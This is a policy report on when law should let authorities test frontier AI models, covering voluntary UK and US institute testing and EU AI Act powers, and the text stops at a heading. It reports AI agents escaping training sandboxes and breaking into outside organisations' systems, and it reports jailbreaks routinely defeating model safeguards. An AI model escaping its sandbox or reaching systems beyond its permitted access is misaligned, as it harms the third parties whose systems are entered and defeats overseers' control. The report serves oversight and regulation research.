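# Testing frontier AI models before release or investigating them afterwards: what the law should require

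## How a model reaches its users, and when a regulator can examine it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Only a few companies can afford to build one. Governments worry chiefly about national security. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, cites the concern that coming models will help malicious people create cyber-weapons and biological weapons. Developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, so lawmakers have tended to decide which models to cover by the amount of computation used in training. The EU AI Act's extra duties begin at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to the news site PPC Land, while the American executive order of 2023 set a threshold ten times higher.

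Governments and researchers disagree about when the law should let a public authority examine a frontier AI model. One approach gives the authority a testing window, which is a fixed period to test the model before a specified step in its release. Another lets the developer release on its own schedule and gives the authority power to demand access, run tests and order changes once the model is on the market. A country can also do both, or do neither and rely on companies to cooperate voluntarily. What the law should require depends on what testers can find at each stage, what harm the state can still prevent, and what is lost when a release is delayed.

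### From training to general release

Development begins with pre-training, in which computers process a very large body of text and other data for months and gradually set the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on smaller sets of examples so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. The developer saves versions of the model, called checkpoints, throughout this process. Only the company's researchers use the model at this stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training inside sandboxes, closed computing environments without live internet access. The company tightened these sandboxes after a security incident in July 2026 involving Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. The developer can still change almost everything, including whether to finish the run.

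The next stage is internal deployment, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines as making a system available for use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. Employees use the model for practical work and may have a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request. The company can also let the model change experimental code or start new training runs, which no outside customer could do. The developer can still alter the model freely, and often does so continuously, by training it on the company's own code or splitting it into variants for different jobs. OpenAI conducts one safety review before internal use and another before release. At other companies, employees may gradually come to rely on an experimental model every day, with no clear date on which internal deployment began.

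While post-training goes on, the developer may let outsiders test the model, usually over a remote connection that leaves the weights on the developer's own servers. Some of these testers are private organisations. Three public bodies matter most for the law:

- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Department of Commerce, went by the name US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and by November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.
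- UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, is a British government testing body with about eight times CAISI's budget of $10 million a year, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).
- The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act.

Outside testers rarely get much time with a model before its release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for such models sets at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Before release, the developer can still retrain the model, add safeguards or postpone the launch. It may also keep changing the model during the test, so that the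 public receives a different version from the one tested.

Many developers then release a powerful model in stages, first to selected organisations and later to everyone. Anthropic released its Mythos model this way in April 2026, and on 2 June it announced that it would widen access from roughly 50 organisations to 200, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. During the limited release, the developer knows who its users are and can close an account. After general release, anyone can sign up, so the developer has less control and has to rely on refusal training, filters and account checks. It can still change or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

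After releasing a model, a developer can train it further, connect it to new tools or let it use more computation on each answer, and any of these can make it more capable. European law treats all such work by the original developer as part of the same model's lifecycle, so later training never produces a new model, as the law firm Orrick explains in its note on the Commission's guidelines, *EU Commission* (2025). A rule that required testing only for new models would therefore miss these updates, unless the law also said which changes require further examination.

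### Five legal instruments

Debates about "pre-release testing" often run together rules that oblige a developer to do quite different things.

A notification duty requires the developer to tell the authority that a model exists or that a release is coming, but it doesn't give the authority access to the model. Under *Article 52* of the EU AI Act, on the European Commission's site, for example, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the computation threshold or learning that it will. According to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, developers can know that they will meet the threshold before training ends because they allocate computing power well in advance.

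An access duty requires the developer to hand over the model for testing, sometimes with its code and training data. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, would require developers to supply code, training data and weights on request. An access duty alone does not delay release, so the developer may launch the model while tests are still running. But if the law requires 30 days of access before release, the developer cannot release the model until those 30 days have passed, whatever the law calls the duty.

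A standstill duty bars the developer from releasing a model until the testing window has ended. The duty only delays release. Without an accompanying access duty, the authority would spend the window waiting rather than testing. Once the window ends, the developer may release even a model that performed badly, unless another power prevents it.

An approval power lets the authority refuse a release. Belfield describes one version, "release gate regulation", in which regulators use independent tests to decide whether to authorise deployment, and can first require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. If the authority misses its deadline, a rule of deemed clearance allows the developer to go ahead. Without such a rule, an understaffed authority can block a release by being slow.

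A developer does not need permission to release a model, but the AI Office can examine it once it is on the market. According to the European Commission, the office has been able since 2 August 2026 to request information and access to a model, require measures against its risks, impose fines, and have the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

An imagined model, Heron, illustrates the differences. Its developer sets the computing budget on 4 January 2027 and starts pre-training on 11 January. Pre-training ends on 26 April. Employees start using Heron on 17 May, sixty partner organisations receive it on 28 June, and public release is due on 9 August. An update on 4 October connects it to new tools.

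| Instrument | What the developer must do | When | Effect on the launch of 9 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification duty, on the EU's two-week rule | Report that training will cross the threshold | By 18 January | None |
| Access duty, on request | Give the authority's testers the model | When the authority asks | None, even if the tests are unfinished |
| Standstill duty with access, 30 days before public release | Hand over the model and wait | By 10 July | None if the handover is on time; otherwise a day's delay for each day late |
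| Approval power | Submit the model and wait for a decision | Early enough for the review to end by 9 August | No launch without consent, unless a deemed-clearance rule applies |
| Post-market access powers | Answer requests, admit testers, carry out orders | From 9 August | None; restriction or withdrawal can follow |

The notice of 18 January arrives four months before any employee uses Heron, when there is no finished model to test. From it, the authority learns whom to watch and roughly when to have testers ready. The date in the last row could be earlier in Europe. Placing a model on the market means first making it available there, and *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, counts any supply for use in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. If one of the sixty partners were a European company, post-market powers over Heron would arguably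 begin on 28 June under that wording.

### Three meanings of "before release"

People use "before release" to mean before a company's own staff use a model, before selected partners receive it, or before the public does. A legislator could set a 30-day window before any of these three dates.

If the window has to end before internal use, Heron would be ready for staff on 17 May but they would have to wait until 16 June to use it. Only this timing covers harm that arises inside the company, where Kwon and Casper say models run with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than any customer gets. They add that internal use shapes the next generation of products, so the public has a stake in it even if every released model is safe. One drawback is that the safeguards meant for customers may not exist yet. Another is that, where internal use grows gradually, the authority and the company could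 disagree about when it began.

If the testing window came before partner access, the company would have to hand over Heron by 29 May. Only the company and the testing body would have the model during the tests, and a finding could still influence which organisations got it first. The voluntary framework in the US executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, published in the Federal Register, also puts the window here, allowing access for up to 30 days before release to "other trusted partners". The law firm Fenwick notes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that public release can be delayed by more than 30 days, because the public usually has to wait for the partner phase to end as well.

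If the window only has to end before public release, the handover falls on 10 July. Testers would probably see something close to the final product, and could learn from the partners' experience with it. But the sixty partners would already have had Heron for twelve days when the window opened, and for six weeks when it closed. If the danger came from one of those partners, or from a thief with access to its account, the test would come too late to prevent it.

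Legal texts differ on what counts as deploying a model. In California's and New York's laws on frontier models, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so Heron would count as deployed on 28 June. Both laws also impose separate duties about internal use. The bill in Congress refers to release outside the developer's custody. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how governments might oversee internal deployment, found that the term could cover more than a public or commercial release in most of the legal texts it examined. The EU definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Kwon and Casper nevertheless read the Act as covering most internal systems in operational use, based on its provisions on putting a system into service for one's own use. No authority has yet tested that reading.

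### Testing capabilities and testing safeguards

The right moment to examine a model also depends on the kind of test, because capability tests and safeguard tests need almost opposite conditions. A capability test measures what a model can do, and a safeguard test measures whether the developer's protections stop people from misusing those abilities.

Safeguards make it harder to test what a model can do. A model that refuses to explain an attack may be unable to explain it, or may only have been trained to refuse. Testers therefore ask the developer for a helpful-only version and ask it to switch off the classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Testers also need time for elicitation, which means using better prompts, tools and further training to draw out the model's full ability. Charnock and colleagues warn that in one to three weeks testers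 can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they cannot build new tests or repeat those that failed.

A safeguard test requires the model as customers will receive it, with every protection on. Testers look for jailbreaks, which are inputs or methods that get past the protections. If a developer publishes only scores obtained with the safeguards on, the model looks less dangerous than it will be once somebody finds a jailbreak. But a high capability score does not show how much of that ability an ordinary user could reach.

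DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed in partnership with CAISI, tests both models' ability and their safeguards. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the models generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67 percent. When a model recognised that a question might serve a harmful purpose, it still answered in most cases.

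Capability tests can begin once a sufficiently trained checkpoint exists, which for Heron means some time in May. Safeguard tests have to wait until the developer has built the safeguards, perhaps only weeks before the public launch, and a later change to a filter can make the results outdated. An authority that received Heron on 29 May could test its capabilities in June, before any partner had the model, but might still have to run more tests in late July to find out whether the filters worked.

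## Voluntary testing by the British and American institutes, 2023 to 2026

Britain set up a government institute to test frontier models in November 2023, but no law let it demand access to them, so it depended on developers' promises. At a summit at Bletchley Park that month, several governments and leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed that governments should help to test models before and after release. They did not settle which models companies would share, how early they would share them, or how much access they would give.

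Press reports soon suggested that little pre-release testing had followed. In April 2024 Politico reported, citing unnamed sources, that neither OpenAI nor Meta had let the institute test its next models, and that Anthropic had released new models in March without such testing. Only Google DeepMind had allowed something close to it, on Gemini models that were not yet fully released. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that the idea was attractive but very hard to put into practice. UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* fits this account, since it shows that the institute's first published test results, in May 2024, came from models that were already public.

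The next summit, in Seoul that same month, produced a more detailed text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed. They promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider, as appropriate, the results of outside tests, including tests by their home governments. They also promised to explain publicly how outsiders had taken part, "if at all", so a company that used no outside testers could comply by saying so. An American company's home government is the US government, so even under a strict reading the commitments gave the British institute no right to test that company's models.

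In June 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its model card recorded that UK AISI had tested a near-final version and shared the results with the American institute. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, inferred that the access was as shallow as possible, since Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. This inference rests on what Anthropic did not say, though the card did describe the techniques for getting past the model's refusals as internal. The commentary expressed concern that testers with shallow access could miss dangerous abilities that users, with much more time, would later bring out.

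In August 2024 the US institute announced written research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI (MeriTalk, *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*). The agreements provided for access to major new models before and after release.

### The joint tests of late 2024

The British and American institutes first published parallel pre-release tests of the same model in November 2024, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). The model was an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released on 22 October.

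US AISI and UK AISI (2024) examined biology, cyber security, software and AI development, and the strength of the safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests. Staff first ran a practice set of tasks and checked the results for signs that a poor prompt or a software fault was lowering the model's performance. They fixed the problems they found before running the full set. In many tasks the model worked as an agent. It received a goal and a list of tools, proposed a command, received the output from a sandbox, and repeated the cycle until it finished or ran out of steps.

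The upgrade appeared to improve the model's cyber security skills only slightly, if at all. US AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that the model solved 13 of the American institute's 40 public challenges (32.5 percent), while the best older model used for comparison solved 14 (35 percent). With 40 tasks scored as solved or unsolved, the standard error at this level is about seven percentage points, so the test could detect only a large gain in ability. UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of them unpublished, which makes it less likely that the model had seen the answers in training. Of the challenges UK AISI rated as apprentice level, the new model solved 36 percent and the best older one 29 percent.

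The biology results depended heavily on how the testers set up the model. On multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, the model scored well below human experts in most categories. Once US AISI gave it bioinformatics software, it outscored the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. A quicker test without the software would not have shown this. UK AISI also tested the model's biological abilities but did not publish its findings.

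Publicly available jailbreaks defeated the model's safeguards in most of US AISI's attempts. UK AISI also got past them routinely, using both public jailbreaks and some methods of its own. Both institutes said that other companies' models had the same weakness. They gave Anthropic their findings before the launch, and Anthropic went ahead. US AISI's summary does not record what the company changed, if anything. Releasing the model was defensible given its modest capability scores, but Anthropic alone made that decision. The public learned of the results on 19 November, four weeks after the model's release.

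US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a second joint report in December, on OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. This time they tested three subjects and did not test the safeguards. OpenAI had supplied an early version without all the protections planned for the public one. That version also made mistakes in calling tools and formatting its answers. The staff wrote workarounds and ran the full set of tests, but some faults remained, so they spent part of the access period repairing their software and then ran everything again. The institutes warned that a version better adapted to using tools might have scored higher.

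On the same 40 public cyber challenges, o1 solved 45 percent and the best comparison model 35 percent. The measure was Pass@10, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in ten attempts. If a model has probability *p* of solving a task on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰. A 5 percent chance per attempt becomes about 40 percent over ten, so a single-attempt score can greatly understate a model's usefulness to an attacker who can easily check whether an attempt worked. o1 averaged 35 percent on a single attempt. Over ten attempts, it solved 18 of the 40 tasks at least once and failed all ten attempts on the other 22. Specialists from two American security agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency, also read the transcripts to judge what the scores might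 mean for real attacks.

The institutes said only that they had "a limited period of access" and did not give the number of days. Because of this limit, they said, users would probably find ways to get better performance from the models than the tests had shown and, in Claude's case, to bypass the safeguards more thoroughly. The institutes had also spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so the scores could understate what a determined user might achieve. They told readers not to take the results as a sign that either model was safe or fit for release. They wanted longer tests before release to reach firmer conclusions, and they also wanted to observe deployed models under realistic conditions. The agreements allowed tests after release, and the institutes planned to run them.

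### How much time outside testers have had

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, that the company had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Some testers had less than a week with its o3 model. Testers had six months with GPT-4, which launched in 2023, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and that it struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation speeds up known tests but helps less with finding dangers that nobody has yet written a test for, as in the GPT-4 example.

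The times that outsiders have reported since then are mostly short.

| Model or occasion | Testers | Time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, released 2023 | Testers before release | Six months | Financial Times |
| o3, 2025 | Some testers before release | Less than a week | Financial Times |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 2025 | Outside evaluators before release | One week | Charnock and colleagues |
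| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator | One week or slightly less | Charnock and colleagues |
| OpenAI's internal models, 2026 | METR, a non-profit evaluator | Six days on site, after an incident | *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* |

Anthropic disclosed both Claude figures in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany a release. A week is about a quarter of the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice. But these figures measure only calendar time, not how many people worked on a test or whether they already had suitable tools. A government team that tested the same company's previous model can learn more in five days than a new team.

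Most outsiders can send a model questions and read its answers but cannot inspect its internal workings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says even this access depends on the developer's discretion, and that access before a launch rarely starts more than a few weeks ahead. It lists the work of CAISI and UK AISI among its examples of deeper access. Private evaluators have often been unable to get a guarantee that the company won't train on their test questions. Without one, a later model may score well because it was trained on the questions, and a test that took months to build loses its value.

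After OpenAI's internal models escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's systems (the last row of the table), METR spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the models had behaved. Ordinary release tests do not place testers inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that most outside evaluators cannot judge a developer's internal safeguards because they never see its live systems. The 2024 agreements covered access to models around their release, but a model can escape from a training environment long before then.

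In August 2025 about 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without publishing its safety documentation at the same time, and the signatories complained that the public could not tell which outsiders had tested it. The company replied that it was keeping its commitments and that UK AISI and other outside testers had examined Gemini 2.5. Both sides could find support in the Seoul text, in which companies promised transparency but set no deadline for each model. Nobody had the authority to settle the dispute, so the parliamentarians could do little more than write to the company.

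### The American agreements of May 2026

Until 2026, CAISI had agreements for early testing with only two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. On 5 May it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI had also renegotiated the two earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that those partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

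The new terms partly addressed the complaints of 2024. They covered testing before and after release and allowed work in classified settings, where testers can use secret information about threats. Developers often supplied versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. Staff from other agencies could take part in the tests, and a taskforce of national security specialists gave regular feedback.

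CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. The figure shows that testing had become routine, but it is not a count of pre-release tests. The announcement groups those with post-release assessments and other research, and gives no breakdown. CAISI also did not say how many of the evaluations had led a company to change anything.

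Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American frontier laboratory was now taking part. That is true only if Meta is not counted as one, since it had joined the Bletchley agreement in 2023 but was not among the five. Chinese developers were also outside the arrangement, although CAISI had published an evaluation of open-weight models from one of them, DeepSeek. A government can test open-weight models without an agreement, but only after the developer has released them to everyone.

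Within a week, the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Rozen, 2026) reported that on 11 May the link led to an error page and later to CAISI's own site. The department and the White House did not immediately comment. A month later, unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal, in a story carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, that White House officials had told CAISI to take the announcement down while they completed an executive order on AI. Nothing suggests that any company withdrew.

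The same officials, according to the story, told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments while the government put the order into effect. CAISI's staff kept testing models internally. Some in the administration saw the instruction as a bid by the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, for more control over testing. OpenAI sided with CAISI and asked the government to give the centre more resources and responsibilities. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) cites two former officials who said that by November the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that officials might alter or tone down findings to suit the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

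### What the companies gave and what they could refuse

By mid-2026 the voluntary system had reached most of the important developers, at least in the United States. UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview that year, and CAISI tested Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Governments had secured this access without passing a law, on terms they could rewrite in months. They had also obtained models without safeguards and help from the engineers who built them, which an ordinary access duty might not secure. Engineers at a willing company can explain why a test failed, but a company that merely complies can provide access and leave the testers to work it out.

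Evidence that the tests led to repairs comes mainly from the companies. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had fixed, within one business day, two security flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on the web for its user. The case supports giving testers access both before and after release, because early access helped CAISI's staff learn how the system worked, but they still needed to attack the released product to find the flaws. OpenAI also had strong commercial reasons to fix these flaws. A finding that called for a costly delay would have been a harder test of the arrangement, and the joint reports of 2024 describe no such case.

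Publication was the least secure part of the system. The two joint reports remain unusually detailed public accounts of government tests on named models, and they set out methods, scores and limits. The British institute still withheld its biological findings, which is easy to justify when a result might help someone make a weapon. The American halt of June 2026 was much broader. In August the White House announced that it had completed a new voluntary testing framework, but according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026), it released neither the document nor the measures that testers would use. Customers, other governments and outside researchers therefore could not check what the tests had covered. This could happen without any company breaking a promise, because the agreements gave the public no right to the results.

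The agreements also gave the government few rights. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* stresses that the companies could withdraw at any time and that CAISI could neither compel disclosure nor delay a release. The companies stayed partly to protect their reputations and partly because leaving might have led to a stricter law. That pressure is weaker under an administration that has said it prefers light regulation, and it is weakest when a company is far ahead of its rivals and has the most to lose from a delay. A developer that discovered a dangerous ability in its own model could lawfully release the model without submitting it for testing.

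## The EU AI Act: powers over models on the market

The EU AI Act gives a public authority the legal right to examine a frontier model, a right the British and American institutes lacked. A company that refuses can be fined, and it cannot end its duties by leaving an agreement. But the Act sets aside no period for testing before release, and lawyers disagree about how far its rules apply before a model is on the European market.

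### From the first notice to a fine

A case begins with the notice required by Article 52, which the developer of Heron, the imagined model, would have to send by 18 January. The notice must show that the model meets the computation threshold. The developer may also argue that the model nonetheless poses no "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, but the European Commission rejects the argument if the evidence is too weak. If a company sends no notice, the Commission can classify the model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative. The Commission's published text of the article does not require the developer to wait for a reply.

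The developer would also have four duties under Article 55. It must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, which is a deliberate search for weaknesses and ways to misuse the model. It must assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and protect the model and its hardware against attack. One of the Act's recitals adds that developers should evaluate a model particularly before first placing it on the market. European law therefore requires testing before release, carried out by the developer. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

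The Code of Practice sets deadlines for some of these duties. It is voluntary, and its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). For each model, a signatory writes a Safety and Security Model Report, which describes the tests, the safeguards and the reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable. The signatory must give the AI Office this report by the time it places the model on the market. The report may be up to 15 business days late if the office considers that the signatory is acting in good faith and the signatory supplies an interim report without delay.

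If Heron first reached Europe with its public launch on 9 August, the full report could arrive as late as 30 August, three weeks into public use. Even a report delivered on time could arrive on launch day, because the Code does not require the developer to delay release while officials read it. The Code also contains commitments on independent external evaluators. Companies that have not signed the Code, which Meta declined to do in July 2025, must show by other means that they meet Article 55.

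Article 91 lets the AI Office request the documents that developers must keep and any further information it needs to check compliance. Each request must give its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

*Article 92*, on the European Commission's site, gives the office the power to test the model itself. The office must first consult the Board, which represents the member states. It can then evaluate a model if the answers it received under Article 91 were insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Investigating a systemic risk does not require a prior request for information, so the office could skip that step in an emergency. The Commission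 may also appoint outside experts to do the testing.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask for the weights, the source code, the servers that host the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have when it evaluates a model. The Commission can make the developer switch off logging of what the testers do, which also keeps the developer from training its next model on their questions. Each decision requesting access sets its own deadline for providing it. The regulation doesn't limit how long an evaluation can last, and the developer can keep selling the model in the meantime.

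Article 93 allows the Commission to have the developer reduce a systemic risk, restrict supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it, although nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The Commission can demand that the developer reduce the risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. Restriction and withdrawal need only be necessary and appropriate. The developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding.

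Article 93 describes these measures as requests, but Article 101 allows the Commission to fine companies that ignore them. The Commission can also fine companies for breaking the rules on models, giving misleading answers or refusing access under Article 92. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For companies with turnover above €500 million, the maximum is therefore 3 percent, or about eleven days of sales. A developer far ahead of its rivals might accept a fine of that size, so the threat of losing the European market probably matters more. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

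### Whether the office can test an unreleased model

A company places a model on the market when it first supplies it commercially in the EU, either separately or as part of a product. A launch in the United States alone does not count. A recital exempts purely internal use only if it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A company that used an unreleased model to screen European job applicants would probably not be exempt.

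Stan wrote that the Commission could evaluate models before release. Article 92 neither grants this power nor rules it out. The argument against this power is that Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models still in that phase. Springlex's *Article 52 Procedure* reproduces the Act's definition of a "provider" as someone who develops a model and places it on the market. On this reading, an unreleased model is not yet a general-purpose AI model under the Act and its developer is not yet a provider, so the office has no power to evaluate it.

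This reading fits badly with Article 52, which requires a "provider" to give notice as soon as it knows that a "general-purpose AI model" will meet the threshold. That moment usually comes before training ends, so the article appears to apply both terms before a model is released. Article 55 also covers risks from a model's development. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model's life cycle begins at the start of its large pre-training run. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, defended the Act in October 2026 by saying that its rules cover the life cycle of models, Arab 48 reported.

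The regulation of July 2026 adds a power that looks even stronger. In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight shows the developer has broken the Act. Such an order could have the same effect as refusing permission to release a model. But a developer can break the Act only if it already has a duty under it, so the dispute about unreleased models matters here too. A company could also argue in court that a power to stop launches goes beyond the detailed rules on evaluations and fines that the Act authorised the Commission to write. No court has yet decided the question.

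The office's legal position is stronger once a model has reached even one European customer, as Heron might on 28 June. Such a staged release would give the office time to test the model before general release, but no rule would require the developer to delay it until the tests ended.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The office first used its powers within a month of receiving them. Virkkunen told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission had demanded information from leading developers about cyber security, safety and copyright. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the letters to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is probably right, because 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler's firm represents model providers.

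Developers of some of the most advanced models received questions about security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. More than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data received questions about those summaries and about copyright.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which raised some doubt about whether companies had to answer them. Under the parallel rules for AI systems, a company need not answer a simple request and risks a fine only if it gives an incorrect or misleading answer. Article 91, which applies to models, does not make this distinction. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* takes the stricter view that a provider can be fined for not responding. The question remained theoretical because every company had replied by 9 November, as Virkkunen told Diário de Notícias in *Bruxelas quer mais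 explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

A harder case arose in the summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies gave the office documents voluntarily. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarises in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Lawyers objected that the research exemption placed testing outside the Act. On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*). A qualified alert from the panel would give the office a ground for an evaluation under Article 92.

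On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them, and how the companies had changed their practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Knowing which models were involved could settle much of the legal dispute, because Article 2 protects testing only until a model is on the market. A company would have a weaker defence if it already sold the escaped model in Europe.

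Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents to the office, as the Act requires. But she told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A duty to report cannot reveal incidents that a company has missed. To find those, the office would need its own testers or access to the systems in which the agents run.

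In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. The sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which would bring them under Article 55 despite the research exemption. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" so far. Five months after the attack on Hugging Face, the office had therefore not yet ordered an evaluation or a corrective measure against either company.

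### Europe's attempt to get access to Claude Mythos

The EU had less leverage over a model that its developer did not offer to the European public. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, most of them American, so they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. UK AISI had evaluated the model before that launch, and in early June the British government was still the only known recipient outside the United States, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*. Yet a model unusually good at finding security flaws could endanger European computers even if nobody in Europe can buy it.

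Investor.bg's *Anthropic дава на ЕС достъп до АІ модела си Mythos*, relying on CNBC's sources, reported that Anthropic had told Brussels it needed permission from the US government, which generally opposed sharing Mythos with other governments. OpenAI, by contrast, gave the EU access to its GPT-5.5-Cyber model in May. Late that month Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, but the two sides then argued for months about the terms, including how much access Anthropic would have to European systems while the agency used the model. The White House also restricted foreign access to Mythos for a time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

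In June, Virkkunen said that access to models would become mandatory "where necessary" from August (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Talks were still under way in August. On 10 September, a Commission spokesman confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, a later model than the one released in April, and credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. Selected partners had received Mythos 5 three months earlier, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). ENISA did not get the newest version, Mythos 5.1. It was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

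The office could not have used Article 92 to shorten the wait before August, because it did not yet have that power. After that, it could have used the article only if Anthropic had placed the model on the European market. One commercial partner in the EU would probably have been enough. If all the partners were American, the Commission would have had to argue that use by their European offices counted.

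Even a successful demand under Article 92 would have given the Commission access only to judge compliance or systemic risk. The talks in San Francisco were instead about joining Anthropic's programme for finding and repairing flaws in members' own systems. An EU agency that wants a model for cyber defence still has to negotiate for it.

### Why the Act works this way, and whether it acts too late

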